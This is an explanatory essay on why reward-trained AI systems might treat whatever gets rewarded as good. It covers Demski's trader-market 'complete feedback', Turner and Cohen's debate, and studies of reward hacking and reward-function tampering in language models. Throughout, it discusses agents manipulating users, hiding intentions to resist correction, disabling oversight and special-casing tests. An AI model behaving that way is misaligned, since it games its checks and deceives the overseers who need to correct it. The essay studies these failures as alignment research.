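The result also doesn't extend to every kind of learner, because it concerns which actions the update rule reinforces. A learner that plans its actions using a model of its reward channel, like the one Cohen describes, could still work out that tampering raises the next score, whatever question the user is asked. If its assumptions hold, decoupled approval removes the incentive to tamper from the training process, but it doesn't rule out any hypothesis about what is good. For example, the hypothesis that whatever the user approves of is good fits every score she sends, including her 0 for tampering.

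### Letting the user revise the reward

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want to avoid judging actions before seeing their results. They argue that an agent trained on such judgments can't discover strategies that its human judges underrate. They expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, and they prefer grounded rewards, which measure consequences such as a user's heart rate, the result of a Spanish exam, or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. A person's report can also count as grounded, for example if she says whether a cake was tasty after eating it.

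No one signal suits every goal, so they suggest that a neural network should select and combine signals according to what the user asks for. Her satisfaction then serves to adjust the network. For the fern, the network might begin with

reward = 0.5 × soil moisture + 0.5 × freshness of the leaves

where each signal runs from 0 to 1. Misting alone would earn 0.5. When the user finds dry roots and complains, the network shifts weight to soil moisture, and misting earns less. Silver and Sutton call this a bi-level optimisation, with the user's feedback as the goal at the top and the grounded signals below it. They see a safety benefit in it, because people can correct a bad reward function by trial and error. If an agent made too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment",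 just as there is none when people set goals for one another.

Steven Byrnes (2025) objects in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a capable agent would find a harmful way to score well on any such combination. An agent rewarded for its user's step count could attach her tracker to a paint shaker, or force her to exercise and stop her from switching the agent off. Byrnes isn't sure he has understood the proposal correctly, but he reads it as a small learner inside the reward function that sets the weights on perhaps a hundred signals. He argues that a clever way of choosing the weights doesn't help if every setting leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous.

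The feedback at the top has the same weakness. An agent rewarded for the user's satisfaction can get more of it by pressuring or changing the user. Silver and Sutton write in a footnote that one may view human feedback as a single reward function that forms the agent's overall objective, with the grounded signals as a means to it. On that reading, the designer has written the user-reward hypothesis into the agent as its goal. Reading the levels separately doesn't remove the problem. If the robot pursues only the current formula but can foresee how her complaints will change it, it gains by persuading her that leaves are all that matters. Misting would then earn 1 instead of 0.5. (An observation-utility agent, which judges the future by its present formula, would have a reason to prevent the change instead.)

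In podcast remarks that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that a system whose overall goal is human well-being would notice people's distress and choose a different combination of signals. He also said, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers", and called for much more research. Byrnes replies that nobody has written down a reward function that gives an agent this goal. A reward function based on signs of distress gives the agent a reason to suppress those signs.

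Byrnes disagrees most sharply with Silver and Sutton about how long correction by trial and error will keep working. He accepts that developers can now train an agent, see what it does, change the reward and try again, and that this will work for some time. He expects it to fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat the next correction as an obstacle and hide its intentions until nobody can correct it. Silver and Sutton's paperclip example works only if people notice the problem while the agent still lets them change its reward, and Silver and Sutton give no reason why a highly capable agent would let them.

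A commenter on Byrnes's post was optimistic for a different reason. Agents that game their rewards also write code that doesn't work and papers that only look good, so developers may have to solve the problem before they can build anything very capable. Byrnes answered that people could hold a reward button and press it only once they were sure of the result, for instance after the money had been in the bank for a while. They could also have an "undo" option for presses they regretted, much like the button that cancels rewards. He thinks this would get a lot of profitable work out of an agent until it became able to seize the button. He doesn't think it would produce reliable AI safety research, because the agent would be rewarded for convincing people, and wrong arguments often do that. The commenter thought that checking such research is much easier than producing it, and they didn't resolve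 the disagreement.

Sutton's public case for AI rests on a different view of conflict. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he advocates "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. An agent that wanted only approval could be a good partner in this sense as long as cooperating was its best way to get approval. Byrnes replies that Europeans could have gained from trading with Native Americans but gained more by taking what Native Americans had.

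Silver and Sutton's method can exclude bad formulas. A user who occasionally checks the roots will get rid of a formula that rewards only fresh leaves, and she needs to give far less feedback than if she scored every action herself. But the method still leaves the robot with a reason to influence her, and it judges every formula by her satisfaction. However she sets the weights, she cannot use them to tell the robot that her satisfaction is only evidence of what she wants.

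## What is complete feedback, and how would it exclude the hypothesis?

Complete feedback would let the fern's owner tell the robot that her satisfaction is only evidence of what is good. She could do this by betting, inside the robot's own system of beliefs, against the claim that whatever she rewards is good. Demski's version of the idea relies on logical induction, a theory in which a reasoner's probabilities are the prices in a betting market.

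### Prices as beliefs

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published the theory in 2016. They wanted to describe good reasoning about statements whose truth a reasoner could work out but hasn't yet, such as "the trillionth decimal digit of pi is a 7". Until someone computes the digit, 10% is a sensible probability. Standard probability theory doesn't allow that answer, because it assumes a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

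In logical induction, every proposition has a share that pays 1 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 0.10 therefore represents a probability of 10%. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares each day based on the prices. One trader might buy shares in any proposition that a quick calculation confirms, while another sells shares whose price rose the day before.

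The prices count as rational if they meet the logical induction criterion, which roughly means that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. (A trader is efficient if its program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.) Suppose nobody has watered the fern for a week, and each morning the market offers shares in "the soil probe will read dry today" at 0.50. The probe reads dry every day, so a trader that buys one share each morning gains 0.50 a day and never has more than 0.50 at stake. If this went on forever, the trader's profits would have no limit and the prices would fail the criterion. To meet it, the market must eventually raise the price.

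Something must determine which shares pay, so *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher, 2017) states the criterion relative to a deductive process, which announces more and more established statements over time. In Garrabrant and colleagues' main application, these statements are theorems.

A computer could in principle calculate prices that meet the criterion. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* describes the algorithm as a prediction market in which every possible polynomial-time trader takes part. A trader's influence on the prices depends on its wealth, which grows when it bets well and shrinks when it bets badly. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, so its value is theoretical.

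A trader plays the part of a hypothesis, and its wealth plays the part of the hypothesis's probability. In a simplified market, the match with Bayes' rule is exact. Let the price be the average of the traders' own probabilities, weighted by wealth, and let each trader bet so that its wealth is multiplied by

its own probability ÷ the price

whenever the proposition turns out true. Now give traders A, B and C the three hypotheses from the twenty days with the fern, and give them 90, 5 and 5 to spend. On the first misleading day, A gives a reward of 1 a probability of 0.05, while B and C give it 0.95. The price is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.14. The reward arrives. A is left with 90 × 0.05 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 32.1, and B and C have about 33.9 each, which are the percentages that Bayes' rule gave.

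B and C make the same bets on every reward, so they will always be equally rich. A market that settles only bets on rewards and sense-data cannot distinguish them, and neither can a Bayesian learner that observes only those things.

### The trainer's own trader

Demski proposes letting the trainer insert any trader into the market. This trader can bet on any proposition, including one that no observation will ever settle.

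Take the proposition "the day with dry roots and fresh leaves was good". The owner sent a 1 that day, so trader B, which represents the user-reward hypothesis, considers the proposition true. At price p it buys 10(1 − p) shares, that is, ten shares if they are free and none if they cost 1. Trader C, which represents the view that only watered plants are good, sells 10p shares. The market clears when purchases equal sales:

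10(1 − p) = 10p, so p = 0.5

Even if the owner sends a hundred more rewards of 1 for misted ferns, neither B nor C has a reason to change its order for shares in the proposition, so the price stays at 0.5.

Instead, she could insert a trader, T, that sells 10(1 − p) shares at every price, which is exactly the number that B buys. The market then clears when

10(1 − p) = 10p + 10(1 − p), so p = 0

B still wants to buy, but T sells B every share it asks for, so C's opinion determines the price.

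The owner does better to have T oppose B only on propositions about what is good. If T also reversed all of B's other trades, it would remove B's influence everywhere, but it would lose money betting against B's forecasts of the owner's rewards, which are accurate. Limiting T's opposition lets her reject B's valuation and keep B's model of her, which she couldn't do by sending rewards.

Demski considers the objection that this isn't complete because traders bet on propositions and not on one another, so each trader's influence might be a latent quantity that the trainer can't reach. He answers that one trader can effectively vote against another by working out the other's trades and balancing them, as T does. A designer could also let the user change the traders' weights directly, or let the traders bet on each other's weights.

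A reader of Demski's post asked him to explain the mathematics, especially how inserting a trader amounts to feedback. Demski agreed that his explanation, which he had first written as a private message, was inadequate, and he thought the idea deserved a better write-up. The market with B, C and T shows how the proposal could work, but it leaves out much of logical induction.

This example omits the traders' budgets. In the full algorithm, a trader can't keep placing orders whose losses it couldn't cover. At a price of 0, T sells ten shares for nothing and would owe 10 if the proposition turned out true. If it could sell only four shares, the price would fall only to 0.3. The trainer therefore needs enough money in the market to outweigh the hypotheses she opposes, and the designer has to decide how much to give her.

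The full market also prices many propositions together, and a trader's order for one share may depend on the prices of all the others, so solving a single linear equation no longer gives the prices. *bounded oracle induction* notes that logical induction relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous functions that here guarantees suitable prices exist.

### Bets that nothing settles

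The toy market has no deductive process either, so its shares never pay out. A share in "the fern's roots are dry" could pay out if someone dug and found them dry. It is much less clear what event could make a share in "the misted day was good" pay out, and if none can, its price may seem meaningless.

The criterion still constrains such prices, because a trader can profit without waiting for a payout. If shares in "the misted day was good" cost 0.3 and shares in its negation cost 0.5, a trader can buy one of each for 0.8. One of the two must be true, so the pair is worth 1. And if the price kept swinging between 0.3 and 0.7, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain 0.4 each time. Prices that meet the criterion must therefore eventually become consistent and settle.

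But they could equally settle at 0.9 or 0.1. The result depends on the traders the market started with and those the trainer has added. She can still change the balance among the traders after the learner has started work and she has seen what it does, unlike a trainer who can only send rewards.

Complete feedback lets the owner express any judgement she has, including a wrong one, but she doesn't discover what is good by using it. If she sincerely believed that misting was good for ferns, she could insert a trader that raised the price to 1, and no payout would ever show her mistake.

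### Beliefs, desires and edits that don't last

One commenter on Demski's post found it confusing because logical induction concerns beliefs, whereas corrigibility, the property of being open to correction, seems to concern desires. Making an AI believe that the sky is green would be a strange power for a trainer to have, and it wouldn't obviously make the AI easier to correct. People can judge whether a plan is desirable separately from whether it is plausible, and the commenter thought there were good reasons for human brains to keep these judgments separate.

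Demski replied that logical induction can handle uncertain quantities as well as propositions, and that a designer could use such a quantity to represent how desirable something is. He compared this with the scores in Q-learning. Each score is a forecast of future reward, so one could call it a belief, but a program that acts on these scores can find its way through a maze like a rat looking for cheese. Similarly, if the household robot chose the action with the highest price for "this action is good", T's trades would change what it did.

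A designer can keep beliefs and desires separate. One related model has traders that bet on beliefs in a market, bid for actions in an auction and vote on values in an election. But the traders earn money partly by taking actions that lead to reward. If that reward came from the user's phone, the traders best at getting her to press the button would grow rich and could then use their wealth in the election.

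Demski also doubts that a system can avoid making decisions by limiting itself to beliefs, because people act on forecasts. Suppose the robot only predicts how the fern will do. If it predicts that the fern will be dead by Friday, the owner stops watering it and it dies. If it predicts a recovery, she keeps watering and the fern recovers. Both predictions would come true, so a system trained only for accuracy could make either one, even though the owner cares which.

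The same commenter had a more technical worry, that later learning could counteract the trainer's edits. Learning continually changes a system to reduce some measure of error, so it will work against any edit that increases that error, and may undo or bypass it. For example, suppose the trainer wants the robot to stop misting and inserts a trader that always bets against "the user will send a 1 for a misted fern". The user does send 1s, so the trader keeps losing. When its money runs out, the price returns to where it was. If the trainer keeps giving it more, other traders will earn steady profits by betting against it.

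The commenter accepted that this doesn't happen when several outcomes are equally accurate and the feedback merely selects one of them, as with the two forecasts about Friday. Prediction error doesn't favour either forecast, and the commenter would describe such feedback as choosing a utility function. B and C likewise predict the same rewards, so the trainer can't use rewards to choose between them. If she uses other means to make the robot favour C, the change doesn't increase the error on anything the robot observes, so reducing that error doesn't require reversing it.

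She loses this protection if she tries to correct the robot's values through its forecasts. Demski described a correction that might require this in a 2020 discussion. He wrote that the most accurate model of a reward traces it to the button, whereas the desired model traces it to some kind of values and may predict less well. A trainer who discouraged the accurate model would be working against the learning process, with the result the commenter described. She can avoid this conflict by letting the robot believe that rewards come from the button and opposing only the further claim that rewards are what matter.

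### Feedback that carries over to similar hypotheses

T excludes one trader, but similar traders are easy to construct. Let B′ represent the hypothesis that whatever makes the owner reach for her phone with a smile is good. She smiled on the misted day, so B′ places the same order as B. The market now clears when

20(1 − p) = 10p + 10(1 − p), so p = 0.5

and a single new trader has undone her work. She can cancel B′ as well, but she can't expect to think of every variant.

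A Bayesian learner that lets its trainer strike out hypotheses has the same difficulty. Suppose the intended hypothesis has a probability of 40%, B has 30%, and two variants of B have 20% and 10%. If the trainer strikes out B, the remaining probabilities must again add up to 100%, so the variants rise to about 29% and 14%. The trainer has said that B is bad, and the learner now gives more credence to the hypotheses most like it. Demski wants the learner to give them less, treating the trainer's verdict as evidence against all the hypotheses that resemble B.

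Demski had listed this and related requirements in 2020 in *Learning Normativity*, where "normativity" means correct behaviour, in the loose sense of the word "should". Norms emerge from a complex negotiation between people, so he doesn't assume that they maximise some fixed quantity. His main example is language. Children learn to speak correctly from adults who make mistakes, and learn to tell a typo from a correct spelling. Nobody can state all the rules of English, but the rules people can state are useful, and most speakers recognise good English more reliably than they produce it. So there is plenty of evidence about correct usage, but neither the evidence nor any list of rules defines it.

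This led Demski to require that a system learn without perfect feedback. The owner should be able to say that she is only 80% sure the cactus needs water. More ambitiously, the system should be able to reinterpret her earlier feedback. Suppose she has sent a reward of 1 for a misted fern every week since March, and in June she explains that she was judging by the leaves. The robot would then treat those earlier rewards as evidence of how the fern looked rather than how well it had been cared for.

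A reader of the 2020 post suggested building this ability in by having the robot assume that the owner chose her words or rewards because she expected them to give it a certain idea. The robot would then work out what the idea was. Players of the word game Codenames reason like this when they ask why a teammate gave one clue and not a more obvious one. Demski agreed that a system must come to see feedback as an attempt to communicate, but he didn't want to hard-code one model of communication, because a system that relied on it could never improve on it. He would rather find a way for a system to learn at every level, and then teach it about communication along with everything else.

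For the watering robot, feedback at different levels might include:

- "Water the fern today" (what to do)
- "Healthy roots matter more than fresh leaves" (what is good)
- "When I praise the plants in front of guests, I'm being polite" (how to learn what she considers good)

She could also comment on how the robot should learn to interpret politeness, and the list could go on. But she can't give feedback at infinitely many levels, so what the robot learns at one level has to help at the others. Demski warns in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that otherwise the robot would remain very uncertain about the higher levels and could hardly learn anything at the lower ones either.

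Demski also wants the trainer to be able to judge the system's thinking. The robot might water the fern properly today after reasoning, "She'll check the soil this evening, so misting won't work." Its action was right and its reward deserved, so neither gives her a way to object. With feedback on the process of thought, she could mark this pattern of reasoning as bad without having to work out what harm it might do later. (She would need to see the reasoning first, and Demski acknowledges that making a system's thoughts visible is a hard problem of its own.)

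Demski asks for feedback on the whole process, with no part exempt, so that hypotheses have to judge one another and themselves. This is meant to avoid a problem with the obvious two-level design, in which ordinary hypotheses predict the data and a set of judges learns from the trainer's examples which of them are harmful. The judges would extend her verdict on B to B′. But they are learned hypotheses too, and *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* points out that they are just as likely to be harmful as those they judge. A third level that judged the judges would have the same problem.

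This makes learning much harder to describe. The probability the robot gives a hypothesis may now depend on that same probability. And when the robot observes a reward, the hypotheses that predicted it become more probable as usual, but what they imply about other hypotheses also gains weight, which shifts the probabilities again. Demski thought this seemed to violate Bayes' rule and that it was unclear how it should work. He didn't expect any single requirement to take many years to meet, but the difficulty is in meeting them all at once.

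In *Learning Normativity*, Demski attempts a design built from quantilizers. Each quantilizer helps to select the goals, the set of trusted options and the degree of optimisation for the next generation, and the process repeats until further rounds make no difference. The trainer can give feedback at any level, but Demski found that the design permanently fixes how her feedback is interpreted. He also found that harmful members of the starting generation could introduce subtle faults into all later ones and then disappear, so that the trainer would find nothing to object to in the finished system. His later approach to giving feedback on hypotheses uses inserted traders.

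Another reader questioned whether people can give good feedback about thinking. Someone who easily sees that a wilting fern needs water may overlook important considerations when asked how a robot should learn about wilting. This reader also thought that Demski was asking for more than safety requires, since a system with a reasonably good idea of helpfulness might do well enough. If so, the trainer might need only a few levels of feedback, but one of them would still have to address how the robot interprets her rewards.

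### Feedback that hasn't arrived yet

Traders can profit from predicting what the owner will do. If she is going to insert T tomorrow, the price of "the misted day was good" will fall from 0.5 to 0. A trader that foresees this can sell a share today and buy it back for nothing tomorrow. Such sales push the price down in advance, so the robot begins to follow her correction before she gives it.

Demski gives an example in which this goes slightly wrong. If the system predicts that the user will soon tell it that staying still is best, it will stop immediately. The robot might stop with the fern half out of its pot. If the owner wants it to keep working until she speaks, she can plan to tell it instead to stay still from that moment until she says otherwise. The robot can anticipate this instruction without stopping early, because the instruction applies only from the time she gives it.

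The example also suggests why such a system might not resist correction. A robot that already acts on the feedback it expects gains nothing by stopping the owner from giving that feedback. Demski claims only that the system has no incentive to avoid feedback "in some sense", and says he still needs to articulate that sense better.

Acting on expected feedback is risky because the robot can influence the feedback. Suppose the price of "misting is good" is 0.2, but if the robot gave its owner a talk on the benefits of misting, she would insert a trader that raised the price to 0.9. If the robot trusted the future price, it would see the talk as a way of finding out that misting is good. This resembles the user-reward hypothesis, with "whatever the user will say in her feedback" in place of "whatever the user rewards".

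The user can give feedback against this version too. Demski writes that she "can and should" do so against the reward version, and the market also lets her insert a trader that bets against "whatever I will endorse is good". By doing so, she tells the robot that her endorsements can be mistaken, which is another reason to want feedback that the robot can reinterpret.

Demski's more specific remedy relies on legitimate feedback, which is feedback the system didn't get by manipulating the person who gives it. The system accepts all the feedback it has already received, but it may or may not trust feedback it only anticipates. The trainer should teach it not to trust feedback it would get through manipulation. If the robot is sure that the talk would be manipulative, it leaves the price at 0.2. If it thinks there is a 25% chance that the talk would honestly inform the owner, it might expect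 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375, and still have no strong reason to give the talk. Demski also wants the system to work to keep its feedback legitimate, so a robot that notices it has been misleading the owner should correct the false impression.

This deliberately treats past and future feedback differently. If the robot could throw out past feedback whenever it suspected manipulation, it could also claim manipulation to discard corrections it had received honestly. But accepting all past feedback means that feedback obtained through manipulation counts too. If the owner hears the talk and inserts her trader, the price rises to 0.9, and she has to discover the mistake herself.

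Legitimacy is also hard to reconcile with the original criterion. Suppose the robot keeps giving talks like this for other reasons, each on a new topic, and each talk raises the price of some claim from 0.2 to 0.9. A trader that bought before every talk and sold after it would gain 0.7 each time. If prices did not reflect the coming rise, the trader could profit without limit, which the criterion forbids. A market that does not treat manipulated feedback as legitimate must therefore either cancel such gains or meet a different criterion.

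### Traders that manipulate the trainer

A trader might even cause the feedback it profits from. Suppose trader D buys shares in "misting is good" and "telling the owner about the benefits of misting is good". If D is rich enough, it raises both prices, and the robot, which acts on them, tells the owner about the benefits. She is persuaded and inserts a trader that supports misting. If D bought ten shares in "misting is good" at 0.5 and can now sell them at 0.9, it gains 4 and has more influence over what the robot tells her next.

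A trader that merely happened to support both claims would grow in the same way as D, so D doesn't have to contain a plan to deceive anyone. Demski treats this as an inner-optimiser problem, in which a learned component pursues its own aim inside a larger system. He separates it from corrigibility but doesn't claim to have solved it, and he says his approach is safe only if the trainer gives feedback against such hypotheses.

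He thinks that she starts from a better position than a trainer who sends rewards. In reinforcement learning, every hypothesis has the same incentive to get reward, so any hypothesis that finds a way to manipulate the user gains from it, whatever else it predicts. In the market, different hypotheses compete for different kinds of approval. If the owner comes to favour misting, D gains and a trader that supports watering loses, so some traders profit when she learns that the talk was misleading. She can also insert a trader against D directly. This helps only if she notices in time, and D has grown by changing her mind about what she would need to notice.

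For this reason Demski calls complete feedback necessary for safety but not sufficient. The owner can insert any trader, but she still has to work out which one to insert, and she can't bet against a manipulative hypothesis that she doesn't recognise. She also has to teach the robot the difference between informing her and manipulating her, which people often disagree about.

He bases his claim that it is necessary on wireheading, human manipulation, and the human simulator from Christiano and colleagues' work. For systems that receive feedback only on whether statements are true, he adds hypotheses that steer events through their predictions. The fern that lives or dies according to the forecast is a small example.

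The commenter who worried about edits also disputed this, arguing that a capable AI doesn't need a world model that could contain any program. A designer could restrict it to a simpler kind, such as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with probabilities linking them, and the AI's ability to pursue goals would come from other parts of the system. Hypotheses that steer events would then never get into the world model, so nobody would need feedback to remove them. The commenter also asked whether observation-utility agents, which judge plans by their present utility function, couldn't solve wireheading and manipulation in principle. These replies limit Demski's claim. If a designer can keep a harmful hypothesis out from the start, or give it an extremely low prior, the trainer doesn't need a way to reject it later. Complete feedback is necessary only where the designer can't do this and nobody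 can correct the learner in any other way.

Demski ends with two open technical questions. One is what guarantees a learner with complete feedback could have. Mathematicians have proved limits on how badly Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method that considers every computable hypothesis, can predict its observations. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* points out that these limits cover only predictions of sense-data. A Bayesian learner can update on a verdict such as "B is false", but no comparable theorem shows that it will learn well from a series of them. Complete feedback needs guarantees for every kind of proposition, and Demski expects that a modified logical induction criterion could provide them. In his sequence *Pointing at Normativity*, the post after the one on complete feedback is called "Judgements: Merging Prediction & Evidence". A market with inserted traders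 already merges prediction and evidence in a simple way, since the robot's predictions and the owner's evidence are both trades.

Demski also asks whether a system can avoid two bad incentives at once. Suppose the robot values its present plan for the fern at 10. It sees a 30% chance that the owner's aunt will persuade her to give feedback that the robot considers illegitimate and that would reduce the value to 0. The robot could rewrite itself to ignore such feedback, but would lose 1 in value by doing so. It therefore estimates a net gain of 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. But if the robot is wrong about legitimacy, and the aunt knows more about ferns, it has blocked the correction it needed. The designer could remove this incentive by making the robot treat all future feedback as legitimate. The robot would then have no reason to ignore the aunt's advice, but it would also have no reason to avoid giving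 the owner the talk.

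## Do networks trained by reward form this hypothesis?

The watering robot's hypotheses came as a list, and a trainer in Demski's market can look up each trader's bets. A neural network provides no such list or record. It consists of millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and reward affects it only by changing them. To find out whether a trained network treats whatever gets rewarded as good, researchers have to study its behavior and, with language models, the reasoning it writes before answering. Some researchers doubt that training by reward leads networks to the user-reward hypothesis at all.

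### What a reward does to a network

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained networks will not, in general, come to care mainly about reward. A note that he added in 2023 limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly and don't build a model of the world to plan with. The family includes PPO, a common method for training language models. In REINFORCE, its simplest member, the update after each action is

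θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

This is the update from decoupled approval, except that R, the reward for the action the network took, replaces the user's score for a different action. As before, α is the step size, but θ now stands for the network's weights.

Suppose the robot's network has a single weight, θ, and waters the fern with a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 this is 50%. If the robot waters the fern, the gradient is 1 minus the current probability, which is 0.5. With α = 1, a reward of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability of watering to 62%. A reward of 0 leaves θ unchanged.

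R appears only in the training program. The network's inputs are the camera image and the probe reading, so after a thousand rewards it may water the fern almost every time without representing the reward, the button or the user in its weights.

Turner's example is a robot that puts trash in a can while a person presses a reward button. When the person presses it, the network is processing information about trash, so the updates strengthen the computations that recognise trash and steer the arm. Later the robot may learn that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason why it would then want to press the button, since nothing in its training has strengthened thoughts about updates. If the robot cares about trash, it has a reason not to press the button, because it can foresee that doing so would turn it into a robot that cares about buttons and leaves the trash on the floor.

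Turner asks why anyone would expect a network to think early in training that putting trash away leads to reward, and then to have that thought strengthened. If all the training took place in a blue room, he argues, the network could equally think that putting trash away leads to blue walls. He also rejects the argument that training must produce a reward-seeker because it selects for high reward. If a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching goals and for reaching red things just as strongly as it does for getting reward.

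Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner points out that they assume the learner explores far more than any real agent does. A learner that met their conditions would travel across the world to take a very rewarding drug it had never needed. He accepts that AIXI, an idealised agent that plans over every computable environment to maximise its reward, would take control of its reward channel, but he doesn't think real training leads towards AIXI.

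Turner also allows for exceptions. Someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may come to care more about reward, because the reward can strengthen that thought. He thinks that some people do care about reward for its own sake, and he expects capable agents to value it somewhat, though not primarily. In 2022 he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. He has since conceded that such a model has learned the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, which makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

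### Would a capable network have to work out what is rewarded?

Cohen's main reply, which uses a series of unfamiliar video games, is about what a network must be able to do rather than how an update works. He extends the argument beyond games in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, where he argues that a network that had found it effective to work out what earns reward in new games would at least consider doing the same elsewhere, and would find it effective there too.

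The update formula doesn't contradict this. A network with fixed weights can learn a new game in fifty plays only if the score is among its inputs. Training then strengthens whatever parts of the network use the score to choose actions. The feedback it sees need not be the number R in the training program. On Hear This Idea, Cohen described a chat assistant that treats remarks such as "perfect, that's great" as evidence about what it should do. Such an assistant could interfere with what its microphone picks up to get those remarks, even if it had never seen a numerical reward.

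The inference from new games to all other tasks is weaker. Most networks can't observe their training reward while they work, and one given only familiar tasks can do them by habit. Cohen expects such networks to be of limited use, so his argument is about systems more general than a program that only plays chess.

Turner and Cohen also disagree about what human behavior shows about trained networks. Turner treats human brains as reinforcement learners that start out more or less blank, so he finds it informative that most people don't devote their lives to stimulating their reward circuits. One of his reasons for thinking brains start out this way is that the genome could hardly locate a learned concept such as death in a brain and attach a fear to it. Cohen attributes people's behavior to innate drives, which a trained network would lack. He answers that people feel attracted to others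 before any experience could have rewarded the attraction, so genes can evidently attach motives to some concepts, however hard that seems.

Turner has shown that a network can earn rewards without representing them. Cohen makes a good case that a very general network would come to represent something close to reward. But a network that represents reward might still treat it only as evidence of how well the fern is doing.

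### Several motives for the same behaviour

A slightly larger network shows how little the rewards decide. Suppose it scores each action with two weights:

score = u × (1 if the action wets the roots) + v × (1 if the action will bring a reward)

The network waters with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−D), where D is the score for watering minus the score for misting. On days when the owner checks the soil, watering wets the roots and brings a reward, while misting does neither, so D = u + v. Each reward for watering then raises u and v by the same amount. One network could start with u = 1 and v = 0.2 and another with u = 0.2 and v = 1, and both could be trained until each weight has risen by 2.

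| Probability of watering | Starts with u = 1, v = 0.2 | Starts with u = 0.2, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner checks the soil, before training | 77% | 77% |
| Owner checks the soil, after training | 99% | 99% |
| Only misting brings a reward, before training | 69% | 31% |
| Only misting brings a reward, after training | 69% | 31% |

The networks behave identically whenever the owner checks, and no amount of training on those days changes what they do when she doesn't. If a network didn't represent future rewards at all, its second term would be 0 and its v would never change, which is Turner's case. In a real network, one term might grow faster than the other because the network computes it more easily, not because of the rewards.

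If the owner also rewards misting on days when she can't tell the difference, each of those rewards raises v and lowers u. With a step size of 0.5, two such rewards are enough to make v the larger weight in the first network. Like the question-answering agent in Friedl and colleagues' theorem, a network that predicts a reward for misting but waters anyway receives no reward to reinforce its good choice.

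Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris developed a more general account in December 2025, the behavioral selection model. It starts from a diagram of what an AI's actions can cause. One possible effect is that whatever drove the action, which they call a cognitive pattern, survives training and goes on to influence what the AI does in deployment. The model predicts that patterns whose actions in training do most to bring about their own survival are the most likely to be there afterwards. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of the two, describes three kinds of pattern that do equally well by this measure:

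| Pattern | What it aims for | What might follow in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Its own selection, or something just upstream of it, such as reward | New and inventive ways of getting reward, including manipulation |
| Schemer | Long-term power for some other goal, with selection as a means | Disabling oversight, or steering the training of later models |
| Kludge | A collection of things that happened to get rewarded, such as passing tests and flattering users | Familiar bad habits, but probably no competent pursuit of unprecedented plans |

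A fitness-seeker that aims for reward acts on the user-reward hypothesis, or on a version of it with a scoring program in place of the user. In training, all three would cheat wherever cheating is rewarded, so a developer can't tell from a record of cheating which one she has.

The follow-up also acknowledges that the model omits reflection and culture. An AI that reflects on its motives might change them, and this could matter more than selection. Culture explains much of human motivation that selection in the ancestral environment does not, and it could similarly shape the motives of deployed AIs that remember and communicate with one another. The model also assumes that a single way of behaving is best in training. It is most useful for comparing the motives that would survive selection under a given set of rewards, and it does not estimate how probable each one is.

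### Cheating on tests and tampering with rewards

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, treats specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering as closely related names for one weakness. They are worth distinguishing when asking what motivates a model, because a model that hardcodes a test's expected outputs has found an unintended way to pass but need not be motivated by the reward it gets for passing.

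The best-known early experiment on tampering itself is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery, and then gave it a task where it could rewrite its own reward function. It did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Those few cases show that habits learned from flattery can extend to tampering. But a network settled on maximising its reward would be unlikely to have passed up the opportunity so often, and Turner counts the result as evidence for his view.

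In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They studied models that had learned to cheat in the kind of coding environments the company uses for real training, and found that these models also behaved worse in situations unlike the training tasks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explain the finding by supposing that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. (A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs.)

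MacDiarmid and colleagues partly prevented the spread by changing the training prompt so that the cheating no longer went against the model's instructions. This is hard to explain by approval alone, since the cheating earned the same reward under either prompt. What the model learned from a reward evidently depended on how the prompt presented the rewarded action. The experiment therefore shows that misbehaviour spread from one setting to others, but not that a wish for reward caused the spread.

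### Cheating learned from correct answers

Ariana Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested whether better labels would solve the problem. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, they tried to produce a cheating model without ever reinforcing a cheat. They gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems, each with test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, a function had to return the smallest of three numbers, and the faulty test gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. A model could pass all the tests only by writing a special case for the faulty one.

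The experimenters generated solutions under a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its code. The model cheated 28% of the time. They drew ten attempts per problem, kept honest ones and checked them with a second model. They also checked them by hand and caught two or three cheats that the second model had missed. This left 146 honest solutions. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions, with the encouragement to cheat removed from the prompt, and tested it on new problems of the same kind.

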